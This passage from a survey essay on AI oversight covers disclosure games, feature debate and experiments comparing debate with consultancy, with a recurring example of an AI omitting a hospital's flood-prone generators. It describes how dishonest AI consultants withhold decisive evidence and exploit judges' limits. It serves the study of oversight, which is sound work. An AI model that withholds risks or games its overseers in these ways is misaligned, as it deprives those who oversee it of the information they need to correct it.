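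Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study when competition of this kind works. A decision-maker who reasons strategically and is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition, because unravelling already reveals the information. Competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but she needs less prior knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

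According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the truth is fully revealed if, whatever it is, some party wants it known. When two parties' interests are strictly opposed, a mistake that helps one hurts the other, who therefore gains by correcting it. In practice, each decisive fact must be known to someone who can prove it and gains by revealing it.

Each part of this condition can fail. A firm proposing a hilltop site cannot mention the riverside generators if it has never seen the plans. Two firms that both want to build a hospital may criticize each other's sites thoroughly, but neither will mention that the authority could renovate the old building for half the price. Debate between AIs can likewise miss a consideration that neither AI knows about or that neither benefits from raising.

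The facts must also be hard to fake. Vaccari (2023) notes that relying on two informed parties with conflicting interests works when misreporting is prohibitively expensive, and asks what happens when they can misreport at a reasonable cost. An AI can invent a flood survey with almost no effort, so the result applies to AI only where the judge can check the evidence, for example with a tool that confirms quotations, like the one Kenton and colleagues used.

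*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding informants can leave a decision-maker worse off when disclosure is costly. Each informant may disclose less because it expects the others to disclose more.

### Withholding from a buyer who is fully aware

Unawareness is not the only obstacle. Some facts stay hidden even when the buyer knows exactly what the seller could have shown her.

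One reason is that she may have only a few possible actions. Suppose she can only buy at a fixed price or not buy, and she buys only if she expects a quality of at least 3. If sellers of quality 2, 3 and 4 all truthfully state that their quality is at least 2, she expects the average, which is 3, and buys. The seller of quality 4 could prove it but would gain nothing by doing so. The seller of quality 2 therefore makes a sale that full disclosure would have prevented, even though the buyer reasoned correctly.

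Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, analyse this kind of game in general. In their main example, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer takes nothing if she expects quality below 1/2, the product alone if she expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and the product with an add-on if she expects 3/4 or more. The seller earns 1 from the full bundle and, in one version, 0.5 from the product alone. In the seller's best equilibrium, the seller sends the same message for qualities between 1/4 and 5/16 as for those above 11/16. The average quality in this group is exactly 3/4, so the buyer takes the full bundle, although she would take nothing if she knew the quality was 0.3. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, so the model shows that sellers can withhold information but does not predict that they will.

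An overseer who only accepts or rejects proposals is in a similar position. Once an AI has shown enough to get its proposal accepted, it gains nothing by being more precise about the remaining risks. Scoring proposals on a finer scale might help, since unravelling depends on the seller earning a little more for every small improvement in the buyer's beliefs.

Disclosure may also be costly. If showing the certificate costs 1.2, a seller of quality 4 nets 2.8, which beats the 2.5 from silence. Once that seller discloses, silence is worth 2. A seller of quality 3 would net only 1.8 by disclosing, so the unravelling can stop there. At a cost of 0.4 it would continue to the end, since the sellers of quality 4, 3 and 2 would net 3.6, 2.6 and 1.6, in each case more than silence would bring at that stage. For an AI, one drawback of mentioning a risk may be that it takes up space in an answer that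 a grader wants to be short.

Another possibility is that the seller really has nothing to disclose. Suppose that half of all sellers never obtained a certificate and cannot prove it. Sellers of quality 3 and 4 who have certificates still show them, while those of quality 1 and 2 can hide among the sellers without one. The average quality of a silent seller is now

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 2.5 + \tfrac18 \cdot 1 + \tfrac18 \cdot 2}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac18} \approx 2.17$$

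This is more than a certified seller of quality 2 could get by disclosing. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) treat both obstacles as a single cost that only the informed party knows. For a party with nothing to show, the cost is in effect infinite. They find that costs do not always prevent full disclosure, and that a model with varying costs fits companies' earnings forecasts well, including the large amount of bad news that companies volunteer.

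Finally, the buyer may have too little time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the salesman's $N$ facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the $k$ most favourable. Suppose the salesman reports three facts out of ten, and they score 9, 8 and 7 for favourability. The buyer can infer that none of the other seven scores above 7, but can't tell whether one of them scores 1. The overseer would have the same problem with two hundred proposals to review by Friday.

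### What a sceptical overseer can do

An overseer can often make silence informative by asking a question. If she asks where the backup generators are and how high the river could rise, an AI that has the plans and the flood survey can answer. If it doesn't, she can assume the worst and lower the grade. She is then like the buyer who knows about certificates, because she has a specific fact in mind and knows that the AI could have reported it. A rubric has much the same effect when each unmet criterion counts against the answer.

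Neither method works for a question she has never thought of, because she can infer nothing from silence on it. But she only needs to come across the question once. If one of her two hundred proposals mentions generators in a basement, she can count silence about them against any of the other 199, provided she hasn't finished grading them.

She might also have a general suspicion that something is missing. This is coherent, and Halpern and Piermont model it with "shadow propositions", which stand in for whatever a person vaguely suspects but cannot name. The buyer in their disclosure example suspects that the seller knows some rating she doesn't. They assume that the seller's silence leaves her estimate unchanged, but a warier buyer could lower it. They also argue that discovering one blind spot can reasonably change a person's beliefs about other matters, and they reject reverse Bayesianism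 for people who reflect on their own unawareness. An overseer who has just learned about the generators therefore has some reason to trust the rest of her list less.

Suspicion penalizes honest reporters who have nothing to disclose. In the market where half the sellers have no certificate, if buyers treated every silent seller as quality 1, certified sellers of quality 2 would disclose, as intended. But the sellers with no certificate would also be treated as quality 1, even though their average quality is 2.5. An AI that searched carefully and found no further problems would be in the same position as these sellers.

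When the overseer doesn't know what might be missing, an honest reporter also cannot prove that it left nothing out. A seller can answer suspicion about a rating by showing it, but an AI that has reported the flood risk, the generators and everything else it found may still be suspected of omitting something. If the overseer deducts the same amount from every answer, complete answers lose as much as incomplete ones, and nobody has a new reason to disclose. If she deducts less for each extra risk mentioned, she rewards padding, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that the answers will become longer and less accurate.

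*Worried about Adverse Product Effects?* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2010) adds a reason for caution. In its model of a monopoly seller, consumers and the seller together may be better off when consumers are unaware of possible harmful effects than when they are uncertain about them. An overseer would suffer a comparable loss if she rejected sound proposals because of a worry that she could not specify and the AI could not answer.

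Grossman describes another remedy. When quality is too hard to describe or verify, the seller can offer a warranty against a visible event, such as a car breaking down. The buyer only has to recognise a breakdown, so the warranty covers even causes she has never thought of. Likewise, an overseer could penalise an AI whenever a plan it recommended fails, whatever the reason. The penalty would give the AI a motive to look for dangers the overseer has not imagined, but only if failures come soon enough to affect its training. If the river has a 1% chance of reaching the basement each year, there is a 74% chance that the generators will stay dry for the hospital's first 30 years.

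## Feature debate and how many considerations must be revealed

Rivals who know all the facts and gain by revealing them may still have more to report than a judge has time to hear. The first experiment on AI debate tested what happens when a judge can take in only a few pieces of evidence.

### Six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues had two AI debaters argue about a picture of a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. Each debater named a digit, and then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had four or six. The debaters could not misreport a pixel. The judge was a small image classifier trained beforehand on randomly chosen pixels. It picked whichever of the two named digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

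The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, while an honest debater beat a liar in 88.9% of six-pixel debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because a judge with random pixels had to choose among ten digits, while in a debate it chose between two, one of which was always right. Requiring the liar to name its digit in advance also helped the honest debater. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

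The liar found it especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the debaters could reveal only lit pixels. An honest debater could not point to the dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke, and so could not show that the stroke was missing.

In 2026 researchers ran a more careful version, in which the judge sees four of an image's 36 cells. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant picks all four cells. On handwritten digits, a judge trained on random cells was right 60.6% of the time when it saw four random ones. Four well-chosen cells were enough to raise its accuracy to 99.2%, the same as that of a classifier that sees the whole image. A helper chose the cells that best supported that classifier's answer.

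The researchers first kept the judge fixed, as in 2018. As the consultant got better at choosing persuasive cells, its answers became less accurate, because it found combinations that fooled the judge. At full strength, debate produced more accurate answers than consultancy on all six sets of images, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. But debate was never more than 2.9 points more accurate than averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible choice of four cells.

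They then trained the judge on the cells that the AIs actually chose, and debate was then about as effective as consultancy. When the judge also saw the AI's claimed answer, the consultant and the best debates were both right about 94% of the time on handwritten digits. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by stopping the first AI from exploiting a judge without this training. The result may not carry over to other material, because a judge can learn a lot about a digit from a few random cells, whereas a few random pages from a hospital's plans would rarely include the basement.

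### A world made of features

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a mathematical model called feature debate. A world is a list of features $w = (w_1, w_2, \dots)$, each a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function $f(w)$, also between 0 and 1, such as how suitable a hospital site is. A debate runs as follows.

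1. Both debaters see the whole list, and each names an answer, $a_1$ or $a_2$.
2. They take turns revealing features, $N$ each, with the first speaker chosen at random. The model leaves out lying, on the grounds that the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check that feature and punish the liar.
3. The judge starts with the correct probability for every possible world and updates on the $2N$ revealed features. Her final estimate, $\hat f$, is the expected value of $f$ given what she has heard.
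4. The first debater receives $|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$, and the second receives the negative of this.

Each debater tries to get the estimate close to its own answer and far from its rival's. The debater with the higher answer therefore reveals features that raise the estimate, and the other reveals features that lower it. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and $f(w)$.

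The judge in this model calculates perfectly, and her only mistake is to treat the revealed features as if they had been chosen at random, when the debaters selected them.

### One argument too few

Kovařík and Carey show in Proposition 9 that debate gives the right answer whenever $f$ depends on at most $N$ features. Either debater can use its $N$ turns to reveal every feature that matters, and the opponent cannot prevent this. The judge then knows $f(w)$ exactly, so both debaters do best by giving the true answer at the start.

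According to Proposition 10, this can fail with a single extra feature. If $f$ depends on $N+1$ features, the error in the worst world can be 1, the largest possible. For some questions, the error averages 1/2 over all worlds.

Suppose a site is suitable only if three conditions hold: the budget covers it, ambulances can reach it, and the generators will stay dry. All three do hold, so the true answer is 1. Each debater has two arguments, and the judge initially thinks that each condition holds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The honest debater reveals two of the conditions:

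| Conditions the judge has heard about | Her estimate | If $p = 1/2$ | If $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $p^3$ | 0.125 | 0.000001 |
| Budget | $p^2$ | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Budget and ambulances | $p$ | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The honest debater now has no turns left. Its opponent uses both turns on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the roof. The judge ends at $p$, so the error is 0.5 if she gave each condition a 50% chance, and 0.99 if she gave each a 1% chance. Kovařík and Carey get an error of exactly 1 by drawing each feature uniformly from between 0 and 1 and counting a condition as met only if its feature is exactly 1, which the judge gives a probability of zero.

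They call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. A debater can prove the site unsuitable by showing that one condition fails, but must show that all three hold to prove it suitable. For an overseer who worries about omissions, this imbalance is in the less dangerous direction. If the generators would flood, the opponent needs only one turn to say so. The debate goes wrong when the proposal is sound but its defender runs out of time before showing that all three conditions hold.

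### Questions that never settle

Other questions are hard for both sides. Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of the relevant features equal 1 and 0 otherwise, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any unrevealed feature can flip the answer, so the judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until she has heard them all. With $N+1$ relevant features, neither debater can reveal them all alone, and either can keep the estimate at 1/2 by revealing none. Both debaters therefore answer 1/2, and the error is 1/2 in every world.

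This judge at least knows that she is unsure. Now suppose that each feature equals 1 only 1% of the time, and that three features are relevant, all of which happen to equal 1. The judge's estimate starts at 0.03, jumps to 0.98 after the first feature, falls to 0.01 after the second, and reaches 1 after the third. She is almost certain at every stage, and each new feature reverses her opinion. Something similar could happen with the hospital if she learns first that the generators are in the basement, then that the basement has flood doors, and then that staff leave the doors open for ventilation. After any one of these facts, she may feel that she has heard enough.

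Kovařík and Carey suggest a way to detect this kind of failure. If the outcome depends heavily on which side speaks last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In the model, the largest error is at least half the gap between the outcomes under the two speaking orders. An overseer can test this without knowing anything about the features, by running the debate again with the order reversed. But a debate can pass this test and still be badly wrong, as in the example with three conditions, where the judge ends at $p$ whichever side speaks last.

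A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that has an innocent explanation. Kovařík and Carey model this with pairs of features, each pairing an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely fix. Until a debater mentions one of them, the pair doesn't affect the judge's estimate. Once the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. A question may contain many such pairs, or a problem that takes several turns to explain away.

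Suppose the opponent of a good hilltop site mentions a fault beneath it, and then a history of landslides nearby. If the site's defender uses both of its two turns to explain that the fault is inactive and that the landslides were on another slope, it has none left to discuss the budget or the ambulances.

### Adding up pros and cons

In the examples so far, the meaning of one fact depends on others. Feature debate does better when the evidence is more like a list of pros and cons. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and, given that answer, each piece of evidence is independent of the rest. It is then convenient to write a probability $p$ as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1, and 88% becomes about 2. By Bayes' rule, hearing a piece of evidence $w_j$ adds a fixed amount to the log-odds:

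$$\text{ev}_j = \ln \frac{P(w_j \mid \text{yes})}{P(w_j \mid \text{no})}$$

Because the amounts are added together, the order of speaking makes no difference. Each debater does best by using the $N$ strongest arguments on its side.

Suppose the question is whether the riverside site is the better choice. There are three arguments for it, with strengths 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and three against it, with strengths 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3. The judge starts at even odds, and each side may make two arguments. She ends at

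$$0 + (2.0 + 1.0) - (1.5 + 1.2) = 0.3$$

If she had heard all six arguments, she would have ended at $3.5 - 3.0 = 0.5$, the true answer in this model. Her final belief corresponds to a probability of 57%, whereas the full evidence supports 62%.

The error is small because the two sides left out similar amounts, 0.5 and 0.3. Debate does much worse if one side has many modest arguments. Suppose there were ten more arguments against the riverside site, each of strength 0.3. The log-odds given all the evidence would then be $-2.5$, a probability of about 8%. The debaters would still choose the same four arguments, and the judge's estimate would still be 57%.

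### A bound on what remains

A judge who knows how many arguments exist can limit how wrong she might be. Let $K$ be the total number of relevant features. In the example $K = 6$ and she has heard $2N = 4$, so two remain. Suppose that each debater presented its strongest arguments first. The last argument for the site had a strength of 1.0, so no unheard argument for it can be stronger than that. Likewise, no unheard argument against it can exceed 1.2. In the worst case, both remaining arguments fall on the same side and are as strong as that side's last one. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths of the two sides' last arguments, her log-odds can therefore be wrong by at most

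$$(K - 2N)\,\max(s_1, s_2) = 2 \times 1.2 = 2.4$$

The actual error is only 0.2. But if we bound the two sides separately, the full evidence could put the log-odds anywhere from $0.3 - 2.4 = -2.1$ to $0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3$, a probability between 11% and 91%. The judge learns very little from the bound here. The bound would be more useful if the last argument on each side had a strength of only 0.1, because the maximum error would then be 0.2.

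The debaters have no particular reason to present their strongest arguments first, since the total is the same in any order. But by the end each will have used its $N$ strongest, so the judge can get the same bound from the weakest argument she has heard from each side.

If each debater presents arguments from strongest to weakest, the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose one debater has answered yes and the other no, and each may make five arguments. After three each, the log-odds favour the riverside site by 2.0, and the third argument against it had a strength of 0.4. The opponent's last two arguments can reduce that lead by at most 0.8 in total, so the judge can stop there and reach the same verdict. This would help an overseer with many proposals to review and little time, if somebody enforced the order.

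### Claims that the other side can refute

Proposition 10 applies to debaters who can only reveal features one at a time. They can do more if one may make a broad claim and leave the other to refute it. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) showed this in a small example from economics. Each of five equally important aspects favours one of two sides, which gives 32 possible combinations. A listener wants to choose the side that most aspects favour but has time for only two arguments. Nobody can lie about an aspect.

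| Rule | Expected mistakes across the 32 combinations |
|---|---|
| One speaker wins by showing any two aspects in its favour | 10 |
| Both sides show one aspect at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| One speaker shows two aspects, under the best rule | 4 |
| One side shows an aspect and the other replies, under the best rule | 3 |
| One side lists three aspects, and the other wins by showing that one of them is in its own favour | 0 |

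The best rule for a single speaker divides the aspects into a group of three and a group of two, and requires the speaker's two arguments to come from the same group. A speaker with at least three favourable aspects always has two in one group, but a speaker with only two often does not, so the listener learns something from which arguments the speaker was able to present. Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores that kind of information.

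The judge makes no mistakes under the last rule. A side with a majority can list three aspects that really do favour it, and the other side cannot refute any of them. A side without a majority has to include at least one that does not, which its opponent will point out. The same approach works for the example with three conditions. One debater claims that all three hold, and the other must show one that fails. If it cannot, the judge accepts the claim, having checked at most one condition.

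Irving and colleagues built a similar game for people, who argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can describe anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. If one claims that a pixel is green, the other must reveal their one pixel to disprove this or let the claim stand. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie successfully in informal play. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to debate's success, though their model does not include them.

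In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge may need to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation with $s$ steps, and the other points to a step that it considers wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, which takes about $\log_2 s$ bits, and then three more bits to check it. For an input of a million bits, the paper puts the total at around 20 bits, though the debaters still have to cover everything. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the second one never overlooks an error, and that the judge knows $f$.

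Checking a few facts at random can also work, if the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that is true if most published papers support it. Suppose an AI says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers the AI counts as support must be wrong or misreported, and checking ten at random would have about a 94% chance of exposing at least one. If the AI says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper could overturn it, and a critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under their protocol, the critic can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to single pieces of evidence. An argument that a hospital is safe because forty conditions all hold could fail on these grounds.

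### When the judge does not know the features

The judge in feature debate knows which features could matter and how each would affect the answer. An overseer who has never thought of the generators knows neither, and has no value of $K$ to put into the bound. However weak the last arguments were, enough unheard ones could have a combined effect of any size.

She can still calculate how many more arguments, each as strong as the weakest she has heard, would reverse her verdict. In the worked example, one would be enough, because an argument against the site with a strength of 1.2 outweighs her total of 0.3 in favor of it. If the weakest argument against the site had a strength of 0.01, it would take more than 30 such arguments, all against the site. She does not need $K$ for this calculation, but she has to decide whether 30 more such arguments are plausible.

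It does require each debater to know all the arguments on its own side. Weak final arguments show at most that the debaters have run out of important considerations they know about.

Kovařík and Carey also prove an error bound for an unlimited number of features. In this version, each argument reveals one more binary digit of a feature, and feature $i$ can change the answer by at most $L/2^i$. After each debater makes $N$ arguments, the error is at most $L/2^{\lfloor\sqrt N\rfloor}$, which is $L/8$ after nine arguments and $L/32$ after 25. The judge no longer needs to know how many features there are, but she needs to know how quickly their importance declines, which an overseer who cannot list the features is unlikely to know.

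The strengths are also less reliable. Debaters choose the arguments that move this judge most, and a judge with mistaken beliefs may be moved by the wrong ones. Suppose she gives an architecture prize a strength of 1.3 when it deserves 0. The riverside site's defender will mention the prize instead of the argument worth 1.0, and her estimate will rise from 0.3 to 0.6. She may also count evidence twice, for example if she hears about two flood models without knowing that both use the same rainfall records.

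More of Proposition 9 still holds. A debater can reveal every feature that matters, even those the judge hadn't thought of, and this works if she can recognize a feature's importance once she hears it. The students in Bond and colleagues' study could usually do this with their own objectives. But the judge cannot tell when she has heard every feature that matters.

In the earlier example of the site with three conditions, a judge who has never thought about the generators becomes certain that the site is suitable once she hears that the budget and the ambulances are fine. If the generators would flood, the opponent mentions them and she changes her mind. If they would stay dry, she is right. She therefore does better than the fully informed judge in the model, whose confidence stops at $p$, because she in effect assumes that anything the opponent hasn't raised is fine. An informed judge could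 make the same assumption deliberately. Like any rival, the opponent must know about the generators and gain by mentioning them, and here it also needs a turn left to do so. The judge can provide the extra turn, but she cannot tell from the debate alone whether the opponent knows about the generators.

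## Debate and consultancy when the judge cannot see the evidence

In feature debate the judge knows which facts could matter. Researchers have also tested debate with human judges who don't, by asking them questions about a story they cannot read. The debaters have the whole story, while the judge sees only what they write and quote. Afterwards the researchers can check the story for what each side left out, which an overseer of a real AI usually cannot do.

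### Questions about a hidden story

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers choose questions that people often get wrong after skimming the text, and they offer the judge two answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to support each possible answer to a question about a story with an argument of up to 500 characters and up to three short quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments did not help. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't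 Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), writers also rebutted each other's arguments and the judges had five minutes. Judges were right about 75% of the time with only the story and quotations, and about 72% of the time when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not significant.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave the judge no direct access to the story and allowed longer exchanges. Nineteen people, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and debaters.

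1. The judge read the question and both answers, and stated how likely she thought each was.
2. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time. Each could use 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations.
3. The judge commented or asked questions, updated her probabilities, and chose whether to continue.
4. If she continued, each debater wrote another turn, and step 3 came round again.

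The researchers compared this with standard consultancy, in which the lone expert had twice the space per turn. If the judge ended by giving the right answer a probability $p$, after choosing to continue $t$ times, her score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

A judge who continued twice and finished 90% sure of the right answer scored about −0.25, while one who finished 99% sure of the wrong answer scored about −6.7. A judge who stopped immediately and rated the answers equally likely scored −1.

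| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy and needed fewer rounds. Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous, so debate came fairly close. In consultancy, the average judge would have scored better by giving up at the start. She was usually right, but she lost points for the extra rounds and was sometimes confidently wrong. Consultants who defended the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time.

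The difference between 84% and 74% is only just significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy months after the debates began and the mix of participants changed during the study.

GPT-4 showed no such difference, partly because it was unconvincing when it defended a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer.

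### More persuasive AIs

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI models as the experts and made them more persuasive by having each write up to 16 versions of its argument per turn (more in some tests). Another model then picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Nobody told either model which answer was right.

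As debaters became more persuasive by this method, judges became more accurate. Both sides improved, but the side with the right answer improved more. But judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suspect that the models already argued well for right answers, so the selection mostly helped them find misleading arguments for wrong ones.

These trends come from tests with AI judges. With the most persuasive version of GPT-4-Turbo, human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively. Within months of the GPT-4 result, AI experts were producing the same gap between debate and consultancy as human experts had. Training on a judge's approval also selects for persuasiveness, so an overseer who hears from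 only one AI should expect to judge less accurately as that AI improves.

The result depends on the quotations. AI judges' accuracy fell when they read arguments without quotations and rose when they read quotations without arguments. Khan and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could make up a different story if the judge had no way to check quotations.

### The evidence that never reached the judge

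Both groups went through the sessions in which a human judge chose wrongly and looked for the causes. The table gives the main causes as percentages of the mistakes under each protocol. A mistake could have several causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
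| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| The honest side used its evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| The judge overlooked something clear | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| The judge stopped too early | 8% | 25% | – | – |

The 2023 figures are based on about 25 mistakes per protocol, so 52% is about 13 consultancies and 46% is about 11 debates. Khan and colleagues examined 161 mistakes and found the same pattern.

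The usual problem in consultancy was that the consultant withheld the decisive passage. Skilful consultants quoted lines that seemed to support their answer and avoided lines that would have refuted it. In debate, an opponent could supply the missing passage, and the judge was right more often. When the judge was wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had not used a passage that would have settled the matter, even though it had the whole story and a strong incentive to win. Often it repeated a quotation from an earlier round instead.

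Suppose two AIs have the complete plans for the riverside hospital, and one of them argues against the site. It would win if it mentioned the generators in the basement, but it may argue about traffic instead because it overlooked the basement drawing or misjudged what would impress the judge. So giving a debater the facts and a motive to reveal them doesn't guarantee that the judge will hear them.

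Michael and colleagues expect that as AIs become more skilful, honest debaters will miss less and consultants will hide more. Khan's results on persuasiveness support this for the models of that time. But dishonest debaters will improve too, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the dishonest debaters in their study may have missed strategies that would have worked.

Judges also ended debates too early. In a quarter of the debates that went wrong in 2023, the judge stopped after a single round, before anyone could answer the opening statements. In another 8%, the judge changed her mind and ended the debate immediately. Requiring one more round would easily prevent both.

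### More quotation, less coverage

Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did. An average human consultancy contained about 1,600 characters of new quotation (5.8% of the story), compared with about 980 (3.5%) in an average debate. Consultancies ran for more rounds, and consultants also quoted slightly more in each round.

Michael and colleagues think a consultant needs quotations because the judge has no other reason to believe what the consultant says. In debate, a claim becomes more credible when an opponent with access to the same story does not dispute it, so a debater can make some points without quotations.

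An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a long, well-documented answer covers what matters. The 5.8% shows that judges could receive more of the source and still do worse. It averages honest and dishonest consultants together, so it doesn't show that the dishonest ones quoted more. The AI with the hospital plans could quote forty pages accurately and leave out the page with the basement.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is smaller when the judge can read the passage herself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* takes this as a sign that some of debate's benefit comes from retrieving evidence rather than better checking. Retrieving evidence is a large part of what an overseer worried about omissions needs.

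### What the judge's own questions add

Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they read a finished debate or questioned the debaters after each round. With AI judges, questioning made accuracy slightly worse. The researchers had expected questions to help, since a judge can use them to steer the debate towards the points she is least sure of.

Their two forms of consultancy differed only in who asked the questions: a human judge in one, and GPT-4-Turbo in the other, with a human reading the transcript afterwards. They found no significant difference between these either. This comparison does not test whether questions help in consultancy at all, but there is some evidence that they do. With AI judges, accuracy in consultancy rose with the number of rounds, because dishonest consultants became less convincing under further questioning. Michael and colleagues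 also describe human judges who drew out the right passage through careful questioning.

Even so, the judges in these consultancies could ask whatever they liked, and most of their mistakes involved evidence they failed to extract. They also knew the question and both possible answers, so they could guess what a passage supporting the other answer might look like. The overseer of the hospital decision has no such clue about the generators.

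She can ask a general question, such as "What is the strongest objection to this site?" A dishonest AI can answer with a minor one, such as difficult parking. If it says it found no serious objection, she has the same problem as the judges in Khan and colleagues' study. As in the disclosure games, she cannot tell an honest consultant who has no contrary evidence from a dishonest one who is hiding it.

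### Is assigned consultancy a fair comparison?

In these experiments, the consultant had to defend whichever answer it was given. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that this makes consultancy needlessly weak. He proposes open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend and training rewards it for convincing the judge. If true answers are easier to argue for, even an AI that would like to deceive will learn to choose them.

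Suppose the hilltop site is the right choice. After hearing the best case for it, the judge would give it an 80% chance of being right. After hearing the best case for the riverside site, she would give that site 60%. In standard consultancy she hears one of these cases at random. Either would take her above 50%, so she accepts the site she hears defended and is right half the time. In open consultancy the AI chooses which site to defend. It gets a higher reward for defending the hilltop, so it always does, and she is always right. If the two percentages were swapped, she would still be right half the time in standard consultancy but would always be wrong in open consultancy.

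Roger argues that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate. If a judge's reactions are noisy, a debate may go to the wrong side by chance. A consultant that cannot predict the noise does best by choosing the side that is more convincing on average. The consultant can also work through a long calculation before it commits to an answer, whereas a debater is assigned its answer, so an honest calculation would be useless to it half the time. He gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with suitable training, would beat both standard consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

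A commenter who had worked on the consultancy experiments replied that random assignment was meant to give debate and consultancy the same starting point, not to be a practical way to get answers. If an AI chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, a judge could accept every answer and be 90% accurate without checking anything. The commenter added that debaters can choose their answers too, so the fair comparison is between open consultancy and open debate. Roger agreed that debate gains the same benefits when it is used as a training reward.

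Another commenter questioned whether the truth is more convincing when a non-expert hears only one side. An expert could give her a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and she might accept either one on its own. In a debate she would have to compare them. Roger conceded that when AIs are very capable, open consultancy will probably do worse than debate, but said experiments would have to show when this begins to matter.

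The second objection is stronger for omissions. It may be easier to persuade the judge to accept the riverside site because the judge has never thought about flooding. An open consultant would then choose that site and not mention the generators.

Kenton and colleagues compared open debate and open consultancy using AI judges. On tasks where the judges could not see the source text, they were more accurate overall with consultancy. But when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges did much better if an opponent argued back. Kenton and colleagues did not train the consultant to be as convincing as possible, which Roger considers important, so their result does not test his prediction.

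*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) strengthens the comparison differently, using a "double consultancy" in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer but neither side responds to the other. Comparing this with debate isolates the value of rebuttal.

### A judge who expects the AI to be right

People usually consult an AI because they think it is probably right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recreated this expectation in two experiments by telling participants that the AI was correct most of the time but not always. The AI was right on 75% of the questions.

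In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question the AI freely, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. People finished at 71% accuracy, which is lower than they would have scored by accepting the AI's answer every time. Those who had read both sides reached 73%, against 69% for the rest, a difference that was not significant. The people who had read both sides did do better on the questions where the AI was wrong, which matter most for oversight, but that comparison was exploratory and needs repeating.

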